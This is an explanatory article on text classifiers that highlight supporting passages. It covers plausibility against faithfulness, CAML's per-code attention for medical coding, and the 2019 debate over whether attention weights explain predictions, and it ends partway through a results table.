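# Text classifiers that highlight the passages supporting their labels, and how far those highlights can be trusted

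## What rationales are and what they are supposed to show

Text classification is the task of assigning labels from a fixed list to a piece of text. Spam filters do this, as do programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative or attach diagnosis codes to hospital notes. *Text Classification* (Minneker, 2026) describes three forms of the task, which are binary (two possible labels), multiclass (one label out of several) and multilabel (any number of labels at once). Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled.

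Some classifiers return a rationale along with the label. A rationale is the part of the input text, in tokens or sentences, that the model presents as support for its label. Rationales in this sense are extracts, so they contain only words from the document.

Given the invented film review "This film is a dull mess from start to finish.", a classifier might return the label "negative" together with the words "dull mess". It reads the review as a series of tokens, which *Words, Morphemes, and Characters* (Mueller, 2026) defines as the units of input to a language model, usually smaller than words. For simplicity, this example counts each word as one token and ignores the full stop, so the review has ten tokens, from "This" at position 1 to "finish" at position 10.

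Inside the classifier, a text encoder turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In current encoders that vector also depends on the neighbouring tokens, so the vector at "mess" carries some information about "dull". A smaller component, the label head, converts the encoder's output into one score per label, and the label with the highest score becomes the prediction. In outline:

label scores = head(encoder(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ))

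where x₁ to xₙ are the tokens. *UNIREX* (2021), a framework for extracting rationales, adds a second output: a list s₁, …, sₙ with one importance score per token, each indicating how strongly that token influenced the model's choice of label. Keeping only the highest scores turns the list into a highlight. Other models skip the scores and make a yes-or-no decision for each token.

That definition depends on whether a passage influenced the model. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven English datasets with labels and human-marked passages, defines rationales more loosely, as snippets that support outputs. The difference matters because anyone can judge from the review whether a snippet supports the label, but not whether it influenced the model's computation.

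### From training aid to explanation

Rationales began as highlights that people made to help train more accurate classifiers. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, wanted classifiers to learn from fewer labelled documents. They took 2,000 film reviews, half of them positive, and asked annotators to highlight the phrases that showed whether someone should see the film. One author annotated 1,800 reviews, marking an average of between eight and nine phrases in each.

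To use the highlights in training, they made copies of each review with one marked phrase deleted. They then required the classifier, a linear model based only on which words occur, to be less confident about each copy than about the original. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. With highlights on only half of those reviews, it reached 91.7%.

Two of their side results bear on what a highlight can mean. A classifier trained only on the marked phrases did worse than one trained on reviews with those phrases cut out, so a classifier can evidently learn a lot from words that no annotator would point to. A human rationale also records one person's reading of the text, and the annotators sometimes disagreed. In four cases, text that one annotator had marked as support for a positive label overlapped with text that another had marked as support for a negative one, as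 in "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

*Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2016) applied the method to neural networks. Its model gives a sentence more weight in the summary of a document if it resembles the sentences that annotators marked. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) instead trained a model without human highlights to produce its own as justification for its predictions. They explicitly contrasted this aim with that of earlier work, which had used rationales to improve prediction. Higher accuracy is enough to show that highlights work as a training aid, but highlights that serve as explanations have to meet other standards.

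### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two such standards, which many authors had conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its prediction. For the ten-token review, "dull mess" is plausible because any reader would accept it as a reason to call the review negative, but it is faithful only if the classifier relied on those words to reach its label.

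A system can easily give explanations that are plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an extra component that learns from human explanations and then explains the decisions of a separate classifier. Suppose the classifier has picked up a quirk of its training data, in which "start to finish" occurred mostly in bad reviews, and labels the review negative for that reason. A highlighter trained on human markings will still select "dull mess", because that is what people select. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give a judge. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend could mistake the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

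*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an example of the reverse case. The paper introduced LIME, a method for explaining any trained classifier using only its inputs and outputs. LIME removes words at random from a document, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a short list of weighted words to those changes. The paper applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts on atheism from posts on Christianity with 94% accuracy. For one post, the highlighted words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

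Readers would not find that rationale convincing, but it described the classifier well. *LIME*, an April 2016 blog post by the method's developers, reports a test on a similar classifier. Removing "Host" and "NNTP" from a post lowered the probability of "atheism" from 0.57 to about 0.31. The rationale was useful because it showed that the classifier would fail on posts without those headers.

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) goes further by removing unimportant words one at a time for as long as the prediction holds. This often leaves one or two words that make no sense to a person, while the model remains as confident as before. Such a result is weaker evidence of what the model used, because the remaining words are enough for the prediction but the model may also have relied on others when it had the whole text. Classifiers also use shortcuts other than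 email headers. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) gives the example of argument classifiers, which tend to rely on a topic's vocabulary and miss the structure of the argument.

Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness because people cannot see the model's computation. They also rule out comparison with correct labels, because an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Nor do they accept improved decisions by users as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with highlighted content words and make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answers.

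What remains is indirect testing, and Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions beneath the existing tests:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations of near-identical cases should then agree.
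- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

The last of these gives highlights their meaning and justifies deleting the highlighted words to see whether the prediction changes. It is also doubtful, and Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse it. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, point out that "good" affects a prediction very differently when it follows "not". A score for "good" alone cannot reflect that difference.

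Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it loses information and will disagree with the model on some inputs. Because such counterexamples can always be found, strictly labeling a method "unfaithful" does little to show whether it is good enough to use. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues had already conceded that an explanation can often be completely faithful only if it is a full description of the model. The graded view is sensible, but it leaves open the harder question of how much faithfulness is enough for a given use. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still describes the validation of faithfulness measures as an open problem.

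There is less agreement on whether plausibility is worth pursuing at all. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue, since an explanation can persuade whether or not the model was right. Brinner and Zarrieß want rationales to be faithful and also resemble human ones, because they think both properties make an explanation more useful. Their position has a practical argument in its favor, since someone checking a label can go straight to a well-chosen sentence and judge whether it supports the label, regardless of how the model chose the label. But such a sentence doesn't help the reader predict how the classifier will handle the next document.

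### Scoring a highlight against a human one

Researchers commonly measure plausibility by comparing a model's highlight with a human rationale, the text that an annotator marked as support for the correct label. Suppose that an annotator marks tokens 3 to 6 of the review and a model marks tokens 5 to 7:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
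| Token | This | film | is | a | dull | mess | from | start | to | finish |
| Annotator | | | × | × | × | × | | | | |
| Model | | | | | × | × | × | | | |

The two highlights share two tokens, "dull" and "mess". Precision is the share of the model's tokens that the annotator also marked, here 2/3. Recall is the share of the annotator's tokens that the model found, here 2/4, or 1/2. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

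F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × (2/3) × (1/2) / (2/3 + 1/2) = 4/7 ≈ 0.57

A score of 0.57 looks mediocre for a highlight that contains both words that matter. The model lost points over "is", "a" and "from" because every token counts equally. Marking only "dull mess" would have raised F1 to 0.67. Marking the entire review would have given a precision of 0.4, a recall of 1 and the same F1 of 4/7, so an indiscriminate highlight would have tied with a fairly good one. That tie depends on the text being short. In a 774-token review, the average length in ERASER's film dataset, highlighting everything to catch the same four tokens would score about 0.01.

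Overlap with one annotator's choice is, in Sun's term, a proxy for plausibility. People may well be convinced by a passage that the annotator skipped. *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026) reports token F1 for highlights in tweets and adds a study in which people had to name the class from the rationale. Neither measure assesses faithfulness. F1 compares only the two sets of marked tokens, so a program with no access to the classifier could score a perfect 1 by copying the annotator.

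### Four designs

What a rationale can show depends on how the model produces it, especially on how much of the text reaches the part that decides the label. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) built their model CAML on attention weights, which are non-negative numbers that sum to one and set how much each position contributes to the model's summary of the text. Lei and colleagues placed a selector in front of the predictor. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (2021) describes multi-task training, in which one shared encoder learns from labels and human rationales together. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked large language models for a label in one prompt and for the important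 words in another.

| Design | Source of the rationale | What the part that decides the label can see |
|---|---|---|
| Attention over the full text | Positions with the largest attention weights | The whole text, as a weighted sum over all positions |
| Selection before prediction | A selector's choice of words | Only the selected words |
| Joint training on labels and rationales | A second output, trained on human rationales | The whole text |
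| Prompting a language model | The model's answer to a request for the important words | The whole text |

When the part of the model that chooses the label sees the whole text, the label can depend on "start to finish" while the highlight shows "dull mess". Joint training makes this hard to notice because it teaches the model to highlight what people highlight. In the 2021 joint model, the component that extracts the rationale takes the predicted label as an input, so the rationale comes after the label and cannot have produced it. In *Explain and Predict, and then Predict Again*, Zhang, Rudra and Anand (2021) add a step to joint training for their model ExPred, in which a second predictor makes the final prediction from the extracted text alone.

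Some classifiers first select a rationale and then predict the label from it alone. If the selector passes on "dull mess from", the predictor has no other input, so DeYoung and colleagues call such explanations faithful by construction. But the other seven tokens can still affect the label, because the selector processes all ten when choosing which three to pass on. Jacovi and Goldberg hold models that are supposedly interpretable by design to the same tests of faithfulness as any other model.

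## How CAML highlights text for each medical code

CAML (Convolutional Attention for Multi-Label classification) is a classifier that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital notes and can highlight a separate passage for each code. Its highlights come from attention weights that it also uses to calculate the label, so they are more closely tied to the prediction than highlights that a separate component adds afterwards. How closely depends on the details of the calculation.

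### The coding task

Hospitals describe each patient's stay with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), mainly for billing and statistics. In the ninth edition (ICD-9), code 428.0 means congestive heart failure and V15.82 means a personal history of tobacco use. Human coders traditionally choose the codes by reading the patient's documents, which is slow and error-prone.

Mullenbach and colleagues trained CAML to predict the codes from discharge summaries, which condense a hospital stay into one document. The summaries came from MIMIC-III, an open-access collection of intensive care records from a single hospital. They used 47,724 summaries for training and 3,372 for testing, with no patient in both sets. The average training summary has 1,485 tokens and about 16 of the dataset's 8,922 codes. The data doesn't mark which words justify each code, so CAML learns its highlights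 from the codes alone.

Most of the codes are rare. *CoLa-ICD* (Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman, 2026) counts 5,336 MIMIC-III codes that occur no more than ten times in the training data. The codes also contain errors. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding* (Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson, 2020) points out that nobody had validated them a second time, and estimates that coders missed the most frequent ones in up to 35% of cases. Billing requirements also influence coding, as Cheng and colleagues note, so some codes may have no explicit support in the summary and therefore no correct passage to highlight.

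### From words to a probability

CAML first converts the text to lower case, drops tokens that contain no letters (such as "500", but not "250mg") and cuts each document off after 2,500 tokens. It then replaces each remaining token with an embedding, a vector of 100 numbers that Mullenbach and colleagues had trained beforehand on the discharge summaries. These are the vectors x₁, x₂ and so on.

The next step is a convolution, which applies the same small calculation to every stretch of k neighbouring words:

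hₙ = g(W ∗ [xₙ, …, xₙ₊ₖ₋₁] + b)

Here W and b are learned parameters and g is a nonlinear function. The result, hₙ, is a vector of 50 numbers that describes the words around position n. An automatic search over settings selected k = 10, the widest window allowed. Padding the ends of the document with zeros produces one vector for every position.

An ordinary convolutional network would now use max-pooling, which keeps the largest value of each feature anywhere in the document. That gives one summary vector, which has to serve all 8,922 codes. CAML instead builds a separate summary for each code. Every code ℓ has its own learned vector uₗ, and the model compares it with each position by taking the dot product uₗ · hₙ. A softmax function then turns these scores into the code's attention weights:

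αₗₙ = exp(uₗ · hₙ) / Σₘ exp(uₗ · hₘ)

The summary for the code is the weighted sum of the position vectors:

vₗ = Σₙ αₗₙ hₙ

Finally, a second learned vector βₗ and an offset bₗ convert the summary into a score, and the sigmoid function σ squeezes that score into a probability between 0 and 1:

ŷₗ = σ(βₗ · vₗ + bₗ)

Since every code gets its own yes-or-no probability, a document can receive any number of codes. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy, which penalises low probabilities for codes that the human coders assigned and high probabilities for the rest:

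L = −Σₗ [yₗ log ŷₗ + (1 − yₗ) log(1 − ŷₗ)]

where yₗ is 1 if the coders assigned code ℓ and 0 otherwise. To produce a highlight, the model returns the words at the position with the largest weight αₗₙ.

CAML has separate attention for each of thousands of codes, but each code adds only 101 parameters (two vectors of 50 numbers and an offset). CAML has 6.14 million parameters in total, compared with 9.86 million for the best plain convolutional network in the same study. The search had chosen 500 features per position for that network and 50 for CAML.

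### Two codes in one sentence

For example, the invented note "former smoker with congestive heart failure" should receive both the tobacco code, V15.82, and the heart failure code, 428.0. To keep the numbers small, we can suppose that the convolution gives only two features per position, the first responding to smoking and the second to heart disease, and that training has produced u = (4, 0) for the tobacco code and u = (0, 4) for the heart failure code.

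| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | former | smoker | with | congestive | heart | failure |
| hₙ | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) |
| Weight for V15.82 | 0.112 | 0.827 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Weight for 428.0 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.102 | 0.754 | 0.102 |

For the tobacco code, the dot products are 2 at "former", 4 at "smoker" and 0 at the other four positions. Their exponentials are about 7.4, 54.6 and 1, so "smoker" gets 54.6 / (7.4 + 54.6 + 4) ≈ 0.827 of the weight. The weighted sum is v = (0.883, 0.030). With β = (6, 0) and an offset of −3, the score is 6 × 0.883 − 3 ≈ 2.3, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.91.

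The same steps for heart failure, with β = (0, 6) and the same offset, give v = (0.021, 0.856) and a probability of 0.89. The model would therefore assign both codes, highlighting "heart" for heart failure and "smoker" for the other code.

The example also exposes a gap between the highlight and the prediction. Substituting the formula for vₗ into the score gives

score = Σₙ αₗₙ (βₗ · hₙ) + bₗ

so each position contributes its attention weight multiplied by a second factor, βₗ · hₙ. The highlight uses only the weight. If β for the tobacco code were (−6, 0), the attention weights would be exactly the same and the highlight would still be "smoker", but the word would now count against the code and the probability would fall below 0.001. A large weight shows that a position had a large share in the summary, without showing whether it raised or lowered the probability. This is one reason why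 researchers dispute whether attention weights explain predictions at all.

Low weights are more informative than high ones, because a position with almost no weight adds almost nothing to the sum. Since each hₙ also depends on only ten words, CAML's weights at least narrow down where the support for a code can have come from.

### Help from code descriptions

A code with three training examples gives the model little from which to learn βₗ. Mullenbach and colleagues therefore built a variant, DR-CAML (for "description regularized"), that also uses the official description of each code. A small convolutional network with max-pooling converts the description into a vector zₗ, and the training loss gains a penalty for the distance between this vector and the code's own parameters:

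L(DR-CAML) = L + λ (1 / n_y) Σ ‖zₗ − βₗ‖

The sum runs over the codes that the human coders assigned to the document, n_y is the number of those codes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Two codes with similar descriptions have similar vectors zₗ, so the penalty makes their parameters more similar, and a rare code can benefit from what the model has learned about a common one. The penalty applies to βₗ, which the model uses to interpret the summary, and not to uₗ, which sets the attention weights, so any effect on the highlights is indirect.

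On the full MIMIC-III code set, where rare codes are the main difficulty, DR-CAML did slightly worse than CAML on most measures. It did better on the 50 most frequent codes, where micro-F1 rose from 0.614 to 0.633, and on the older MIMIC-II dataset, where it rose from 0.442 to 0.457. The form of the penalty may partly explain these mixed results. The sum covers only the codes assigned to each document, so the penalty applies to a code with three training examples in only three documents, and never to a code with none.

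### Accuracy in 2018 and since

F1 here measures the accuracy of the predicted codes, not the highlighted tokens. Micro-F1 pools every pair of document and code before computing precision and recall, so common codes dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the scores of the individual codes, so a code with one example counts as much as a code with thousands. Precision at 8 is the share of a document's eight highest-scoring codes that are correct. Mullenbach and colleagues considered it the most informative measure because a coder using such a system would review a short list of suggestions.

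CAML reached a micro-F1 of 0.539, compared with 0.419 for the plain convolutional network. Its precision at 8 was 0.709, so on average between five and six of its top eight codes were correct. Its macro-F1 was only 0.088. According to the paper, a system that predicted the 500 most common codes perfectly and never predicted the others would have a micro-F1 of 0.842 and a macro-F1 of 0.052.

Later models have improved on these figures, and several keep CAML's attention layer. In *ICD Coding from Clinical Text Using Multi-Filter Residual Convolutional Neural Network*, Li and Yu (2019) replaced the single window with six windows of 3 to 25 words and added further convolutions. Their model reached a micro-F1 of 0.561 on development data, compared with 0.508 for a single-window version equivalent to CAML.

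More recent systems build on pretrained language models. *ACE-ICD* (Le, Haddadan and Thieu, 2025) uses a large language model to expand acronyms in the training notes, turning "tka" into something like "total knee replacement". Its classifier learns from both the original and expanded notes, and re-ranks an earlier model's 300 most likely codes. CoLa-ICD adds synonyms and common clinical phrases to each code's description, and gives each of these terms its own attention weights over the note.

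| Model | Year | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Precision at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2018 | 0.272 | 0.011 | 0.542 |
| Plain convolutional network | 2018 | 0.419 | 0.042 | 0.581 |
| CAML | 2018 | 0.539 | 0.088 | 0.709 |
| DR-CAML | 2018 | 0.529 | 0.086 | 0.690 |
| ACE-ICD | 2025 | 0.627 | 0.132 | 0.794 |
| CoLa-ICD | 2026 | 0.621 | 0.135 | 0.781 |

All of these figures are for the full MIMIC-III code set. Micro-F1 has risen by about nine points in eight years, but models still do poorly on rare codes. On codes with ten or fewer training examples, CoLa-ICD reaches a micro-F1 of 0.194.

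Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained several older models for *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* They used a cleaned version of the data without the rarest codes, so their scores are not comparable with those in the table. CAML scored 0.509, PLM-ICD, a 2022 model with a pretrained encoder, scored 0.597, and a small language model they trained to write the codes as text scored 0.566. CAML is no longer competitive as a coder, but its method of producing highlights is still used.

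### One physician and 100 codes

Mullenbach and colleagues also tested the highlights on a reader. They drew a random sample of 100 predicted codes from the test set and used four methods to pick a snippet from the discharge summary for each code:

- CAML chose the position with the largest attention weight for the code.
- The plain convolutional network chose the position whose features, after max-pooling, contributed most to the code's score.
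- Logistic regression, a linear model based on which words occur, chose the words with the highest total coefficients for the code.
- The fourth method used no classifier at all. It chose the words most similar to the code's official description, with more credit for rare words.

Each method selected four words, and one physician read them with five words of context on either side, without knowing which method had produced each snippet. The four-word length was meant to match what a person would probably mark, although CAML's own window is ten words wide. The physician selected every snippet that adequately explained the code and could also mark a snippet as highly informative.

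| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML | 46 | 22 |
| Match with code description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Plain convolutional network | 36 | 13 |

The paper's examples show how the methods differ. For "Foreign body in main bronchus", CAML highlighted a passage about a bronchoscopy "showing large mucus plug on the left", which the physician rated highly informative. Matching text to the code's description selected advice about medication "to help your body maintain your blood pressure", apparently because of the word "body". For systolic heart failure, CAML highlighted a passage about the heart's valves that received no rating, while logistic regression highlighted one containing "systolic dysfunction", which was rated higher.

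The comparison also favored word matching because it left out about 12% of the pairs of notes and codes in the test set, those where no four-word sequence in the note shared a word with the code's description. The tobacco example would be one of them, since "former smoker" shares no word with "personal history of tobacco use". Abbreviations cause the same problem. Le and colleagues found at least one acronym or abbreviation in 22% of the passages that experts had marked as evidence for codes in a sample of MIMIC-III records. Counting the excluded pairs as failures for word matching would have put CAML ahead, because CAML can always produce a snippet.

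The evidence for this ranking is weak, however. With 100 codes, a result of 46 has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it is not reliably different from 48 or 41. A paired analysis could be more precise, because the physician judged all four methods on the same codes, but the paper gives only totals.

Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2022), in *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, obtained the original ratings but could not reproduce the analysis directly because some of the metadata was missing. They report that the physician rated about 45% of the snippets as either informative or highly informative. That is close to the average of the "informative" column, so the column probably includes the highly informative snippets, which would mean that more than half of CAML's snippets did not get a positive rating. They then trained a classifier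 to imitate the physician's ratings. After allowing for the uncertainty in its predictions, they found the methods essentially indistinguishable, although the classifier agreed with the physician only 67% of the time and added noise to the comparison.

### What the ratings say about faithfulness

The physician judged only whether the text explained the code, so the study measures plausibility. The fourth method, word matching, would choose the same snippet whichever classifier had predicted the code, so its choices carry no information about how any classifier made its prediction. It still scored 48. Since a method can score that well without being faithful to any classifier, CAML's 46 isn't evidence of faithfulness.

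A faithful method can even receive low ratings, just as readers would reject LIME's accurate highlight of "Posting" and "Host". The study does support the more modest conclusion that a model trained only on codes can often direct a reviewer to a passage that a clinician accepts.

Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) report in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* that earlier studies of medical coding had relied on ratings, hand-picked examples or overlap with human markings, and that none had assessed faithfulness. In a version of PLM-ICD, they found that large attention weights often fell on punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits, though the extent varied greatly between training runs. They hypothesize that the pretrained encoder stores information about the surrounding text at those positions. CAML avoids this problem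 because it deletes such tokens and because its vectors cannot carry information from outside a ten-word window. The more accurate encoders that replaced it have no such limit, so a large weight on a word is weaker evidence that the word mattered.

Cheng and colleagues ran a more direct test on CoLa-ICD. For each code, they deleted the five-token span with the most attention and measured how far the code's probability fell. The average drop was 0.097, compared with 0.023 for a random span of the same length. For rare codes, the drops were 0.113 for the attended span and 0.037 for the random one. This shows that the attended text influenced the predictions more than random text did, which physicians' ratings could not have shown. But a random span is a weak baseline, because most of a long discharge summary has nothing to do with any given code. Spans chosen by matching words with the code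 description would have been a harder comparison. The drop of 0.097 is also small in absolute terms, either because summaries tend to mention a diagnosis more than once or because the model relied on text outside the highlight.

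## Whether attention weights explain the prediction

Many researchers read large attention weights as explanations, assuming that the words at those positions were responsible for the label. Several papers tested this assumption in 2019 and drew conflicting conclusions.

### Why a large weight can mislead

In CAML, a heavily weighted position can count against a code as well as for it. The encoder also mixes neighbouring words into each position's vector, so the vector at "film" may mostly carry information about another word. Finally, different sets of weights can give the same output.

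A hypothetical classifier that reads "a dull film" has both problems. Only the word "dull" carries a signal for the label "negative", with a strength of 4. The encoder gives each position half of its own word's signal and half of the previous word's.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | dull | film |
| Signal of the word itself | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Signal after the encoder | 0 | 2 | 2 |
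| Model's attention weights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Alternative weights | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The score is the weighted sum of the encoded signals, 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability of 0.86. The largest weight falls on "film", so the classifier highlights that word. But if we swap "film" for another neutral word and keep the weights the same, the score is still 1.8. Swapping "dull" for a neutral word lowers the score to 0 and the probability to 0.5. The prediction depended entirely on "dull", whose signal reached the summary mainly through the next position.

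The alternative weights also give 1.8, but they highlight "dull". Any other weights that total 0.9 on the last two positions also give 1.8, so the output alone is not enough to determine which highlight is right.

### Correlations, shuffles and adversarial weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, and whether different weights lead to different predictions. They would expect both if the weights were faithful.

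Their main model used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so the vector at each position can carry information from the whole document. For comparison, they trained models with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. They used seven two-label classification tasks, question answering, and a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another.

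They compared the attention weights with two other scores. The gradient score measures how much the output changes when a word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score measures how much the output changes when the word is removed. Kendall's τ measures how closely the resulting word rankings agree, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relationship. The table gives the average τ for each of the two classes.

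| Dataset | Average tokens | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Separate words, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 19 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 179 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Tweets on drug reactions | 20 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
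| AG News (world or business) | 36 | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| MIMIC-III, diabetes | 1,858 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| MIMIC-III, type of anemia | 2,188 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.81 |

With the BiLSTM, attention agreed only weakly with the gradient and leave-one-out scores. Those two scores agreed more closely with each other than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. Attention agreed with the scores much more closely when the encoder processed words separately, which suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the BiLSTM mixes information across words.

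Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither score is a ground truth and that nobody can say exactly how high the correlation should be. Kendall's τ also counts every pair of words, so the order of hundreds of irrelevant words could hide good agreement on the few that matter. Jain and Wallace doubt that this noise explains the result, because it should have lowered the other correlations too.

"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) shuffled each text's attention weights among its positions 100 times, leaving the encoded vectors unchanged, and recorded the median change in the classifier's output. For many texts the change was small, even when the original weights had been concentrated on a few words.

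Finally, they searched for adversarial weights, chosen to be as different as possible from the model's own without changing the prediction. In simplified form, the search for new weights α̃ was:

maximise JSD(α̃, α) subject to |ŷ(α̃) − ŷ(α)| ≤ 0.01

Here α is the model's own set of attention weights and ŷ is the predicted probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of weights differ, from 0 if they are identical to about 0.69 if they do not overlap. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from α was close to that maximum.

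In one negative review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the model put most weight on "waste". The adversarial weights emphasised "was" instead, but the output was 0.01 with either set of weights. Shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

Discharge summaries that the model labelled as positive for diabetes were an exception. Changing their attention weights often changed the prediction substantially, probably because a few words are strong evidence of the diagnosis. Attention weights may therefore explain predictions better for medical codes with equally distinctive vocabulary than for film reviews.

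### Erasing the heavily weighted parts

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention correctly ranks the vectors entering the attention layer, whatever the encoder has mixed into them. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and reran the final layer. Their classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp by rating, with five or ten possible labels.

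One group of models used recurrent encoders and applied attention first to words and then to sentences. In 8% to 12% of test texts, erasing the sentence with the largest attention weight changed the label while erasing a random sentence did not. The reverse was much rarer, so the weights carried some information about which sentences affected the label. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither erasure changed the label, probably in part because texts are redundant. For example, several sentences in a question about sports may each reveal the topic.

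They then erased items in descending order of attention until the label changed, and compared this with an order based on gradients. If attention identified the items that mattered most, erasing a few should have been enough to change the label. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

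The encoder also made a large difference here. Models that applied attention to hundreds of words after a recurrent encoder often kept the same label until a large fraction of the positions had been removed. Models whose encoder covered only two neighbours on each side changed labels much sooner, and those without an encoder sooner still. Without an encoder, attention ranked items about as well as gradients or better. CAML's ten-word window lies between these extremes, so its weights are probably more informative than a recurrent model's, although neither paper tested CAML.

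### The case for attention

Wiegreffe, one of CAML's developers, and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights.

One objection was that a model computes its attention weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. An average IMDB review has 179 weights and a two-label prediction is a single number, so if the weights can be set freely, it is unsurprising that many combinations give the same prediction.

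Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to Jain and Wallace's requirement that an explanation be exclusive, meaning that a very different set of weights should not fit the same prediction. They argued that attention provides "an explanation; not *the* explanation". If a review calls a film both dull and badly acted, for example, highlighting either criticism could be legitimate.

This argument is strongest for plausibility. For faithfulness, it matters whether the model used both criticisms or only one. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the requirement makes sense for people who want to understand how inputs lead to outputs. Jain and Wallace had also recognised that several explanations may be valid, but thought a model should then highlight all of them.

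Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In the first, they forced a BiLSTM to give every position the same weight. F1 for the predicted labels fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. Since attention contributed almost nothing on these datasets, they excluded both from further tests. Their reasoning also weakens part of the earlier evidence, because 20 Newsgroups had produced by far the lowest correlations in the classification tasks.

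They then trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to measure how much attention normally varies. Attention was surprisingly stable on SST. It varied considerably for summaries without a diabetes diagnosis, which makes the very different adversarial weights found for those summaries less remarkable.

Their third test, a diagnostic, transferred the BiLSTM's attention weights to a simpler classifier that processed each word separately. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not have helped a different model. For the fourth test, they trained an adversary, a complete model that had to match the original's predictions while producing different attention weights. Its training loss was:

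L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The subscripts a and b stand for the adversary and the original model. TVD measures how much their predictions differ, and KL measures how much their attention weights differ. λ sets how strongly training rewards the difference in attention weights. The table gives F1 for the predicted labels.

| Classifier and its attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
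|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned normally | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
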